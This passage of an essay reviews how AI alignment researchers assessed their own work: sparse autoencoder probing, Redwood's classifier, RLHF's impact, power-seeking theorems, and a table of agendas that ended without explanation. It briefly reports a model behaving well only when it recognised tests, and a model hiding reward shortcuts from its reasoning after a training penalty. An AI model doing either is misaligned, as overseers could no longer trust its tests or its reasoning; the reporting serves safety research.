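The same project showed how a weak baseline can make a method look better than it is. Most of its probes used only the activations at the end of a text. When the researchers let the autoencoder probes use the whole text, the share of tasks on which those probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When the researchers let the baseline use the whole text as well, that share dropped to 8.7%.

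This was only partly an outside check, because two of the five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind report. Still, Kantamneni and colleagues published the paper at a major machine learning conference and released their code, so sceptics can check the numbers. The shared authorship matters more for the choice of question, since both groups judged autoencoders by probing.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) is a later study that involved none of the DeepMind team. It first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, so the results could be checked against a true list, which real activations don't provide. Each design accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them, including one the DeepMind team had invented, found only 7–9% of the features, while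 the fourth found 43%.

The researchers then turned to real language models and compared normal autoencoders with handicapped ones. In these they had fixed some parts at random values or allowed them to move only slightly from a random start. If the usual measures detect real concepts, the handicapped autoencoders should do much worse. The best of them came close:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
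|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Latents that people can interpret | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Autoencoders with completely random dictionaries were clearly worse at reproducing the activations, scoring 0.58, so training does help. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method. They did not repeat the harmful-intent experiment, but their results suggest that even if the DeepMind autoencoders had done well at probing, that would have been weak evidence that they had found real concepts.

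### The pragmatic pivot

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a larger change. Over the previous year, the team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering", the attempt to work out almost completely how a neural network does what it does. The team now starts with a concrete safety problem, picks a proxy task (a measurable version of the problem that researchers can study on current models), and tries the simplest methods first. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether the work is making progress.

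The post says the team was disappointed with progress in ambitious interpretability, its own and other people's, and that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable part of a network, the rest often compensates, which makes it hard to tell what that part did. Newer models also reason at length and use tools, so a full explanation would have to cover more. The team does not rule out success with more time, and it wants some people to keep trying. But it concedes that, strictly speaking, it is recommending that the field give up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Some readers disputed that recommendation.

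The most candid passage concerns the team's research habits. The team says it made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by tracking how well autoencoders reproduced activations instead of testing them on proxy tasks. It had improved the scores without knowing what an improvement meant. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) admitted to learning little in the first half of 2024. The team's account of its errors is more useful to other researchers than the probing result alone, because someone working on a different technique could be making the same mistake.

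The post's main example also depends on a comparison with a baseline. Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour, but only because the model had become good at recognising tests. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, one of which suggested a test, and subtracted it while the model ran. This raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this crude baseline, despite years of work on them.

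In the post, the team called on other researchers to join its new approach. This is consistent with strategic repositioning, but the dates suggest that repositioning wasn't the main motive. The team had published the damaging result nine months earlier, and by the time Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July, Nanda had already stopped hoping that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models.

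### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In 2021 Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, began training a classifier to catch every description of someone getting injured in stories written by a language model. Injuries stood in for catastrophic actions, which a powerful AI might have to avoid every time. People searched for passages that fooled the classifier, and Redwood added them to the training data, a method called adversarial training.

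Redwood reported its results in an upbeat post in May 2022. In a review that September, it said it had fallen well short of its aim. The classifier still missed injuries in randomly chosen text, and adversarial training had not reduced how often this happened. Redwood also added a note to the May post saying that the original tone had been too positive.

The project did have one encouraging finding. After adversarial training, people needed about twice as long to find a passage that fooled the classifier. Redwood could have presented this as the main result if it had not announced such an absolute goal. In its review, Redwood also cautioned that the project had not shown adversarial training to be ineffective, because poor choices in the training process could explain the failure.

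### An accidental penalty at Google

A more recent disclosure concerns a mistake in training a model, not a failed research agenda. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported that Google had accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to this written reasoning in one training run. The model then openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop in open discussion could have been mistaken for better behaviour.

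Both percentages are necessary, because 36.4% alone would not show that the penalty had made things worse. The disclosure gives other developers a good reason to check their own training for the same mistake. Google also used the accident to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, which makes the mistake easier to admit than one that counted against company policy. Outsiders can't rerun the training to check the claim.

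### The five tests and the choice of baseline

The DeepMind team does best on the first test. It had predicted that probes using a few latents would work better on unfamiliar prompts, and it said that this prediction had failed. It is less clear whether the team judged the work by a standard stated beforehand. Readers learned of the prediction and the result from the same post, so they have to trust that the prediction came first. A dated public note would have removed that need. Redwood does better on this point because the word "never" in its standard leaves little room for reinterpretation.

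Outsiders can check much of the DeepMind evidence because the Gemma models, Gemma Scope and most of the prompts are public, although part of the out-of-distribution data came from an internal Google collection. The team says the work took much of 2024 but gives no figures for staff or computing, and it presents the decisions as collective. When it published, the team had no grant to lose, but its members risked their reputation as leading developers of sparse autoencoders.

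A baseline makes a self-assessment more candid because it makes a mediocre result harder to present as a success. An autoencoder probe that scored 0.95 would look impressive until it was compared with a probe that used less compute and scored 0.999. Critics who doubt the result can also propose a stronger baseline and run it.

The verdict can still depend on which baseline and task researchers choose. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that some favourable results came from comparisons with probes that read only the end of a text. They also describe a test of controlling which language a model answers in, where a simple method working directly on the activations scored 84.5 and its autoencoder counterpart scored 42.3. The gap doesn't show which method is better in general, because the researchers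 applied the two methods at different layers of the model.

Researchers also cannot use a baseline to decide when to stop working on a method. Smith and colleagues wrote that it is extremely hard to distinguish fundamental flaws in autoencoders from fixable ones. Redwood likewise could not tell whether the fault lay in adversarial training or in how it had used the technique, and Soares faced the same uncertainty about MIRI's programme in 2020. But Redwood and DeepMind published enough detail for other people to try a better version and see whether it still underperforms.

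## Individual researchers reviewing their own part in the field

Several prominent alignment researchers have tried to judge whether AI would be safer today if they had worked on something else. Unlike whether a method beats its baseline, this can't be tested by experiment, so they have to guess what would have happened without them. They also have an obvious interest in the answer, so how far readers can trust their conclusions depends largely on whether they bring up the evidence a critic would.

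### Christiano on learning from human feedback

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, largely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became a standard way to turn a text predictor into a chatbot. Usually, people choose the better of two answers from a model, repeating this for many pairs. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model so that the second scores its answers highly.

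Christiano saw RLHF as a first step. People can reward good answers only if they can recognise them, and a very capable model might learn to give answers that look good but aren't. He hoped to move on to methods such as debate, in which AI systems would help people judge answers.

Some people who worry about AI came to think that RLHF had mainly made the technology more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. In January 2023, Christiano (2023) answered them in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, explaining why he had done the work and saying he still stood behind those reasons. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on the harder problems until the basic solution exists, and that most audiences won't care how RLHF might fail if nobody has tried it. He also argued that debate and similar methods need much of the same machinery, and that building RLHF taught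 alignment researchers how to get an idea working in practice.

Christiano thought RLHF research had done little harm. RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", he wrote, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it. He also warned that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang, meaning unused potential that lets progress jump later. People would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to catch up.

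In a footnote he added long after publication, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had placed him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He thought he had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. Researchers rarely volunteer such estimates, but he gave no comparable figure for the benefits of his work, so readers can't compare the two.

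More seriously, the review's original text did not mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF and released about two months earlier. Christiano may have had a good answer to the most obvious evidence against him, but readers could find it only in the comments.

### Habryka's objections

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, immediately brought up ChatGPT in the comment thread. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an older model that had caused far less excitement. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. He also recalled that RLHF's defenders had once said nobody else was likely to do the work, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was bound to happen.

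Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF and had only wanted it to happen sooner. He attributed ChatGPT's success to its easy chat format and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect.

Part of the disagreement turned out to be about scale. Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He thought the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI closer by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought eight to sixteen, partly because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft. Habryka also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. By his figures, RLHF brought powerful AI closer by at least four to eight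 weeks. That is far more than a few days, but the gap is much smaller than the opening exchange suggested.

The remaining disagreement depended on how good a chatbot without RLHF would have been, and none of the evidence settled it. OpenAI had released one GPT-3.5 model without RLHF and a later one with it, and Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI might have changed other things between the two models. Habryka took the erratic public behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a sign of what happens without RLHF, but he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Someone who replied blamed poor training instead, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

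One commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if companies would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner can matter a great deal, and that the size of any harm has to be compared with the size of the benefits. This seems right, but it makes the lack of a figure for the benefit a bigger problem.

Christiano made his most useful admission in the same thread. He had expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results on a fairly small version of GPT-3, and he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could therefore have waited for other people to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on approaches that suited small models. Christiano called this the most compelling argument against his impact. It bears directly on his case, because the main reason to build RLHF early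 was to start on the follow-up work. The review includes his admission that his schedule for two early projects was about 2.5 times too optimistic, but not how far he had misjudged the follow-up work.

### Ngo's history of the field

Richard Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. In August 2026, after leaving OpenAI, he argued that alignment researchers had greatly sped up the capabilities they had meant to stay ahead of. He made this argument in *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a sequence of posts on the history of alignment.

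Ngo thinks the field's informal plan to advance alignment faster than capabilities was too flexible, because a clever person can think of some scenario in which almost any project helps. He traces the results at three companies. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed for larger language models partly because he thought safety researchers needed a model capable enough to discuss human values. Other researchers with safety motives worked on WebGPT, a model that could search the internet, partly because they hoped looking things up would make it more honest. By Ngo's account, OpenAI reused much of WebGPT's code in ChatGPT. Geoffrey Irving, who had already left OpenAI for DeepMind, helped start DeepMind's first large language model in 2020 and later led the work on a chatbot trained with RLHF. Amodei left OpenAI to lead Anthropic, whose first paper presented building a general assistant as a direct way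 to work on alignment.

Many people also used the same overhang argument as Christiano. Someone who wanted to speed up algorithms could say that the supply of chips would limit progress later, while someone who wanted more investment could point to a different limit. Ngo objects that if safety researchers find reasons to speed up every input to AI, nothing is left to slow it down. He adds that hardly anyone challenged such arguments publicly, because the community was afraid to criticise powerful people and reluctant to accuse anyone of self-deception.

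Ngo argues that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals, a pattern he calls pessimization, can't be trusted with great power. He concludes that the term "alignment research" is too corrupted to serve as a rallying cry. He doesn't make the broader claim that faster AI has been bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself to do that calculation.

Ngo shows fairly convincingly that people with safety motives did a lot of the work that led to today's chatbots. He is less convincing when he argues that they were fooling themselves. A former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team commented that he had told the people involved at the time that the honesty argument for WebGPT was bad. If that memory is accurate, the mistake was visible in advance. But other commenters cited old posts in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of OpenAI, praised an early RLHF paper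 for measuring how the method breaks down under too much pressure. Ngo called this surprising and useful evidence, and said it moved him a little toward thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet.

### What Ngo admits about himself

Ngo writes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He remembers Sam Altman, its chief executive, arguing that faster progress would use up a compute overhang and so make AI safer. Ngo says he flinched away from the possibility that Altman didn't mean it. He changed his mind only when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the overhang Altman had said he wanted to reduce.

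Ngo's most striking admission concerns a single downvote. Before ChatGPT, Adam Shimi wrote one of the few posts on why the alignment community so rarely criticised AI companies. When Ngo reread it for his history, he found that he had strong-downvoted it, he thinks because he was scared of the community alienating OpenAI. He writes that he is horrified at "how sycophantic my past self was". Nobody else could have exposed this, because LessWrong does not show readers who cast a vote. The vote is also an example of the fear that he accuses other people of.

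When a reader gave Ngo some credit in the comments for leaving OpenAI, he replied that he had left mainly because the company dissolved the team he worked with. He also granted that readers should be more sceptical of advice to give up money and prestige when it comes from someone who got plenty of both at OpenAI. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher in Prague, had made the related point that people get almost no credit for the harmful work they choose not to do.

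These admissions are mostly about motives. Ngo says he was very unproductive on a 2019 DeepMind project that trained virtual characters to follow instructions, but he doesn't review the research itself. He promises to write more about his own mistakes in the next two posts.

### Ngo's verdict on other people

Ngo gives Christiano some credit for writing a review at all, but finds its arguments "very defensive, rather than an attempt at a neutral evaluation". His main evidence is a result that Christiano's former team had helped produce. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Ngo reads this as a comparison between RLHF and training on good examples, which Christiano had called nearly as good. Beth Barnes, another researcher, objected that the small model had probably learned to please those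 particular raters. Ngo first wrote that this didn't change his point much, then conceded in the comments that it might greatly reduce RLHF's advantage. He still thought Christiano should have mentioned the result and explained why it didn't count.

This is a fair complaint, but "defensive" is a poor test of candor, because a researcher can look honestly at past work and conclude that it did more good than harm. Ngo also suggested that the community should treat any appeal to a hard-to-evaluate "what if" as rationalization unless the person has shown a lot of integrity. Under that rule, few people could defend their record and still count as candid, since nearly every judgement of a research career depends on such a "what if".

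Ngo writes that almost none of the other people with the most influence over the field have published such a review, and he names Yudkowsky, Michael Vassar, Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky. Whether that is fair depends on what counts:

- Yudkowsky wrote at length in 2008 about his youthful plan to build a superintelligence without first making sure it would be safe. Soares's admission of 2020 also covered a programme that Yudkowsky had helped devise. Ngo himself describes a later essay, in which Yudkowsky despaired of solving alignment in time, as a step toward rethinking the field's approach.
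- Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explained in 2016 how he had come to take AI risk seriously after years of doubt. That was before Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, which is the decision that critics most want him to review.
- Shulman had ideas similar to Christiano's at an early stage, according to Ngo, but set them out publicly only much later. Outsiders therefore have less to compare a review with.
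- Vassar is a former president of MIRI. Ngo's post doesn't identify any decision that Vassar ought to account for.

Ngo thinks Irving comes closer in a post about why he joined the UK AI Security Institute. Irving admits to discomfort there more than to error. He wrote that safety work inside companies also speeds up AI. He had hoped the benefits would outweigh this, and still thought the arguments for such work were correct in many cases, but he "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

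Some of the people Ngo criticised corrected him, and others were defended by commenters. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, contrary to what a recent book implied, and Ngo reported this in a footnote. Ngo had also written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's influential paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size. Commenters replied that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and one had heard from a private source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo admitted that he had inferred his claim from Amodei's senior role on the paper, and marked it as retracted. He handled the mistake well, but it shows how much of the history rests on inference about other people's motives.

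Sam Marks, who now leads a safety team at Anthropic, gave the fullest answer from someone still doing the kind of work that Ngo attacks. Marks agreed that he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that he should change course if those choices had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had assumed that the benefits were close to zero. Today's models, for instance, write out much of their reasoning in readable language and mostly refrain from causing the havoc they could. Marks found most of Christiano's arguments solid in retrospect, apart from those about overhang, which he called "bad or half-baked". Ngo replied that nobody can reliably weigh the benefits against the harms as Marks wanted, and that many of the good outcomes looked to him like luck. Neither had a way to measure the benefits, so the exchange ended roughly where Christiano's argument with Habryka had.

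### Turner's theorems and Wentworth's postmortem

Alex Turner's self-criticism concerns theorems about power-seeking that Turner proved as a doctoral student. In a simplified mathematical world, an agent that has been switched off has only one possible future, while an agent that stays on can still reach many. For most goals, the best outcome is among those many futures, so an agent that pursues its goal perfectly will usually avoid being switched off. People often cited the result as mathematical support for the fear that advanced AI would try to gain power.

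Turner later decided that he had misunderstood how the theorems related to real systems. The theorems describe agents that choose whatever earns the most reward. But in reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that strengthens some behaviours during training, and Turner came to believe that a trained system need not have reward as a goal. Turner (2024) wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that because of this confusion, "I personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". He estimated that this and similar early mistakes had wasted tens of thousands of hours of the field's time.

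The mathematics is still valid, and Turner remains proud of the original paper, though he has added disclaimers to it. He has a higher opinion of a sequel that doesn't assume perfect agents and might apply to realistic ones. He had said earlier that he wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner. When a colleague asked why, he answered that the work was better than nothing, but that he couldn't imagine anyone looking back and saying that alignment would have failed without it.

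Turner's admission also supports his essay's argument that many of the standard reasons to expect an AI catastrophe are mistaken. He traces the original error to Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* helped found the field, and offers his own lost time as an example of the damage. That doesn't make the admission less true, and readers who want to use the theorems learn exactly which assumption to doubt.

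John Wentworth's postmortem of December 2024 contains much less of this. He recommends that the field recruit people with the technical skill of a strong physics postdoc, but otherwise he mainly judges other people's choices. His main examples, Alice and Bob, are invented, so they can't dispute what he says and nobody can show that he was unfair to them. Ngo had to withdraw a claim because he had made it about a real person, Amodei, and a particular paper.

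### How the reviews do on the five tests

Turner is the best of the four at naming a specific claim he got wrong. Christiano names one only in the comments, where he explains how wrong he was about debate. Ngo is specific about his own conduct but not about his research, and Wentworth's essay has few specifics about either.

None of the four judged himself by a standard he had published beforehand. This is partly because few people begin a career by writing down what would make it a failure. Ngo later suggested that researchers publish the cruxes behind their decisions, which would help. He does judge the field by its own stated aim of advancing alignment faster than capabilities, but critics pointed out that some people had also hoped to gain influence over how companies build AI, and would count gaining it as a success.

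Outsiders can check Turner's proofs and most of the papers that Christiano and Ngo discuss, but not Ngo's account of why he cast a downvote or his memories of conversations inside OpenAI and DeepMind, on which several steps in his argument depend. The most revealing admissions are often about things nobody else knows, so outsiders can't check them.

Turner and Christiano both estimated the harm, Turner in hours of work and Christiano in days of faster progress. Ngo declined to estimate the total harm because he thinks such estimates are too easy to skew.

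Christiano and Turner had both moved on to other research by the time they wrote. Ngo took a larger social risk by criticising former colleagues by name, but he also had something to gain. He was mentoring newcomers in agent foundations, and he said he wrote the sequence largely to persuade talented people to do more foundational research. One commenter told him that his contrarian views had probably won him more status than he'd had at OpenAI. The sequence therefore looks somewhat like strategic repositioning, although Ngo could have recommended foundational research without mentioning the downvote.

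### Whether people are more candid after they leave

Ngo, Irving and Christiano all wrote their reviews after leaving the companies where they had done the work. Ngo looked for public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano had made while working there and found none, only an endorsement of its safety team. Ngo admits that he and most other alignment researchers at the company did no better.

A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff wrote in a comment on Ngo's post that from 2018 the staff monitored what researchers said in public. They advised anyone who was asked about the risk of human extinction to call such talk alarmist, say that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design, and steer the conversation toward health or climate. According to the commenter, relaxing this advice took months of lobbying inside the company. The commenter declined to say much about DeepMind's relations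 with other labs, because the habit of caution was too strong "even now".

Leaving an employer mainly frees researchers to criticise that employer, which is different from criticising their own work. Christiano wrote his review two years after leaving and still left out ChatGPT. Nanda's team published the failure of its own method while still working at DeepMind. Marks, while employed at Anthropic, wrote that he was publishing less than before. He explained that some of his safety work also made the company's models more valuable, so he would have to fight colleagues to release it.

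The people who leave are also not a random sample. Some leave because they have already lost faith in the work, and they would probably have judged it harshly even if they had stayed. There are too few cases to separate this from the effect of leaving.

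## Research agendas that stopped without a public account

A missing review can do more damage than a weak one, because readers have nothing to correct and newcomers may not even learn that the work stopped. When Christiano reviewed his work on RLHF without mentioning ChatGPT, Habryka pointed out the omission in the comments, and readers ended up with a better account than Christiano had first given. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, the 2023 edition of Arb Research's catalogue, said the field had almost no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed".

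### How to look for a missing document

To avoid the selection problem, we can take a list of work that was under way at some date and follow each item forward. The 2023 edition is a good starting list because it included any agenda that the compilers had heard of and that at least one person had recently been working on. Most entries give a summary, some names, the funders and a guess at the number of staff.

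Agendas often change their names, so it is safer to follow the people and the idea. *Appendices to the live agendas*, a companion post from 2023, has a "Graveyard" of 17 apparently dead ideas. About half of the entries point to a successor, and several have question marks because the compilers weren't sure. None gives a reason for stopping the work. One entry points from an old proposal called HCH to a newer one called QACI, which had disappeared from the list of agendas by 2025.

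An agenda can also be left off a list while someone is still working on it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* omitted the agenda of Steven Byrnes, who studies human social instincts as a possible model for AI, even though he had just posted an update on it. Byrnes noticed the omission, and the editors put the agenda back.

### Fifteen agendas from 2023 to 2025

The table tracks 15 agendas that belonged to a particular team or a few named people in 2023. It leaves out broad categories such as red-teaming because no specific person or team was responsible for them. An agenda counts as continued if the 2025 edition lists work on the same idea, even under another name or by other people. An ending counts as explained if the people who did the work published an account of it. "No account" means that neither the catalogue nor the documents discussed in earlier sections contain one.

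| Outcome | Agenda in 2023 | What happened by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Continued | Learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents (Vanessa Kosoy) | 6 outputs in 2025 |
| Continued | Natural abstractions, on whether different minds form the same concepts (John Wentworth) | 10 outputs |
| Continued | Human social instincts as a model for AI (Steven Byrnes) | 6 outputs |
| Continued | AI control, getting useful work from untrusted models (Redwood Research) | 22 outputs |
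| Continued | Developmental interpretability, on how structure forms in training (Timaeus) | 14 outputs in a wider category |
| Continued | Heuristic arguments, formal explanations of what networks do (Alignment Research Center) | 5 outputs |
| Continued | Debate between AIs (Google DeepMind) | 6 outputs |
| Continued | Open agency architecture, AI with formally checked limits (David Dalrymple) | Merged into "guaranteed-safe AI", 5 outputs |
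| Continued | Externalised reasoning, getting models to think in readable text (Anthropic) | Nothing public in 2024, then 17 outputs as "chain of thought monitoring" |
| Explained | The "sharp left turn", a feared sudden jump in AI abilities (Vivek Hebbar and others) | Postmortem in 2023 |
| No account | Superalignment (OpenAI) | Team dissolved in 2024 |
| No account | Cognitive emulation (Conjecture) | Listed in 2024 as "cognitive software", no agenda entry in 2025 |
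| No account | Interactions between language models (Alignment of Complex Systems group) | In the Graveyard by 2024 |
| No account | QACI, a fully mathematical goal for an AI (Tamsin Leake) | Listed in 2024, no agenda entry in 2025 |
| No account | Boundaries, a formal line between an agent and its surroundings (Chris Lakin) | Listed in 2024, no agenda entry in 2025 |

Nine agendas continued and six ended or faded. Only one of the six has a public explanation, which came from a group of about two people with $269,200 in recorded funding. OpenAI had promised Superalignment computing power worth several hundred times that amount.

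With only six endings, reclassifying one moves the share by about 17 percentage points. A reason that somebody gave in a personal blog post or a talk could easily be missing from the table. The result also depends on the date of the count. In 2024, Anthropic's work on readable reasoning would have looked as if it had ended without explanation, but a year later it was an active area with contributors from several organisations.

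The sample probably makes agendas look more durable than they are, because recognisable teams are easier to follow and the definition of "continued" is broad. The catalogue also leaves out secret work and research that never had a manifesto, which probably end silently more often. Its output counts are rough. AE Studio, a consultancy that does alignment research, pointed out that the 2025 entry for its work gave the wrong titles for three outputs and cited a critique that did not exist.

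An agenda can also continue after one of its leading teams publicly loses confidence in it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025, yet Arb Research listed 44 outputs under "sparse coding" for that year, the second-highest count of any agenda. Other researchers may have had good reasons to continue, but they could at least consider the reasons the DeepMind team had given publicly.

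### The end of Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, in July 2023. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use it to work out how to align much more capable systems. The company aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement. The *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* estimated the value of this computing power at about $100 million and the team's size at around 30 people.

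In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the Superalignment team they had led. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products.

People who followed the field closely disagreed about what had ended. The 2024 edition put only "the name" of the Superalignment team in its Graveyard. A reader, citing news coverage, asked whether the team had gone too, and said they had seen no new work from OpenAI toward an automated alignment researcher. An editor replied that OpenAI's Alignment Science team had some of the same members and was continuing in a similar direction. The reader then agreed that the wider field was still pursuing the agenda. If Superalignment counts as continued for that reason, the table has ten agendas that continued and five that ended, one of them with an explanation.

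The agenda continued elsewhere, but that does not explain what happened to the team. In its 2025 edition, Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda at OpenAI, only the personal views of one researcher, Boaz Barak. It listed Leike as a member of Anthropic's staff.

Leike explained in his posts why he resigned, but he did not report how much of the promised computing power arrived, what the team had learned about its central plan, or whether its leaders still thought four years was realistic. Neither OpenAI nor the team's leaders seem to have published such a review since. It would have been easier to write than most, because the company had stated a deadline and a budget in advance. The team's papers are public, but they don't show whether the plan was failing or OpenAI had given the team too few resources. Other developers need to know, because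 a failing plan would be a reason to doubt the idea of automating alignment research, while a lack of computing power would mainly be a reason to check their own budgets. The idea is still in use, which is why Bowkis and colleagues were warning about it in 2026.

### The successors to RLHF

Christiano had meant RLHF as a first step toward scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they cannot check unaided. According to Ngo's *What just happened?*, three similar proposals were circulating by about 2018:

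- In iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal, many AI imitations of a person would work together on a question too hard for any one of them.
- In debate, Geoffrey Irving's proposal, two AIs argue and a person judges. The hope is that true claims are easier to defend than false ones.
- In recursive reward modelling, Leike's proposal, AI assistants help people evaluate the work of another AI.

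Ngo writes that these ideas were "immediately decoupled" from the engineering their inventors actually did, which was RLHF. He thinks that work differed very little from what a far-sighted person trying to make AI more capable would have done. A strong reading of his claim is that the successors to RLHF never really came.

Research on debate has continued. By 2024, researchers had run experiments in which weaker models judged debates between stronger ones, and one paper had reported that debate with more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. For 2025, Arb Research lists a new debate protocol by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Irving, a study of whether AI debate helps people assess controversial claims, and a sketch by Marie Buhl and colleagues of how a developer could use debate to argue that a system is safe. Google funds some of this work, and the UK AI Security Institute has become a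 second centre for it.

Ngo's complaint is fairer as a description of how companies train their models. The 2025 edition lists six pieces of work on debate, but it estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting models by optimising their outputs, mostly through RLHF and similar methods. Some of those similar methods replace human ratings with feedback from AI, so part of the original idea did reach practice. But the debate work in the catalogue consists of theory, experiments and plans, and the catalogue doesn't describe any of it as a company's main training method.

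Amplification and recursive reward modelling are better examples of agendas that faded silently. The 2023 Graveyard lists amplification with an arrow pointing to recursive reward modelling. The main review that year called recursive reward modelling "supposedly not dead" because the Superalignment team was going to build it. By 2024 the team was gone, and that year's review kept the sentence but replaced "Superalignment" with "OpenAI". The 2025 edition has no entry for recursive reward modelling.

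Ought, a nonprofit that had studied how to break hard questions into small parts, also changed course around 2023. Most of its staff moved to a new company, Elicit, and the catalogue's note reads "details unclear". The closest thing to an explanation for the slow progress may be Christiano's admission, in a comment thread, that debate and related methods needed far larger models than he had expected. Someone trying to learn what happened to amplification would probably never find it there.

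### MIRI's plan to build the AI itself

MIRI has explained why it dropped its original plan of 2000, which was to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky had assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral, and decided within a few years that this was wrong. MIRI then planned to work out how to make a self-improving AI "friendly", or safe for humanity, and to build it. In a video from around 2011, Yudkowsky reasoned that somebody had to do this and that it would have to be MIRI. It is much less clear when MIRI gave up this later plan.

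Ngo had criticised Open Philanthropy's strategy, including its support for OpenAI. In a comment on Ngo's history of the field, Wei Dai replied that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been paying a small team to try to build a self-improving AI. Dai had argued against that plan as early as 2004.

Ngo asked for a source showing that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai cited MIRI's statement of the plan from around 2013 and said that, as far as Dai could remember or find, MIRI did not clearly retract it until much later. Dai also remembered Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, saying in a conversation after 2016 that the institute had been looking for people to join a determined attempt to build AGI. But Dai added that by 2016 MIRI was already shifting its goal to a more limited AI that would carry out one decisive task to make the world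 safer.

Ngo suspected that Dai was overstating how well the plan described MIRI's real strategy. He also argued that the plan would have failed gracefully, since its first step was to solve the theory. But he writes in *What just happened?* that, as he understands it, MIRI was trying to build AGI itself, and he refers readers to Dai's comment. So the two disagree more about the plan's date and danger than about whether it existed.

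The public record suggests that MIRI moved away from its old plan gradually. In 2013 it changed its mission statement to say it would build such an AI only "as necessary", and its director at the time, Luke Muehlhauser, hoped it would not be necessary. Its 2017 strategy update described a "minimal" aligned AGI with just enough ability to end the most dangerous period. Each step replaced part of the plan, which may be why Dai couldn't find a retraction.

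Ngo was right to question the date, because Dai's evidence for 2016 is a missing document and a remembered conversation. But a donor in 2016 would have had the same difficulty, and more reason to care about the answer. MIRI could have settled the question with a paragraph giving the date and reason for the change.

### Innocent reasons for silence

One commenter on the 2023 edition said that writing a critical review of somebody else's agenda had taken something like 100 hours each time, over about three attempts. Reviewing one's own work may be quicker. But 100 hours is about five weeks for somebody working half time, which is what the catalogue estimated for the boundaries agenda in 2024. For a team of 30, it is less than a tenth of one week's work. Lack of time is therefore a good explanation for why the smallest agendas ended without a public account, but a poor one for why Superalignment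 did.

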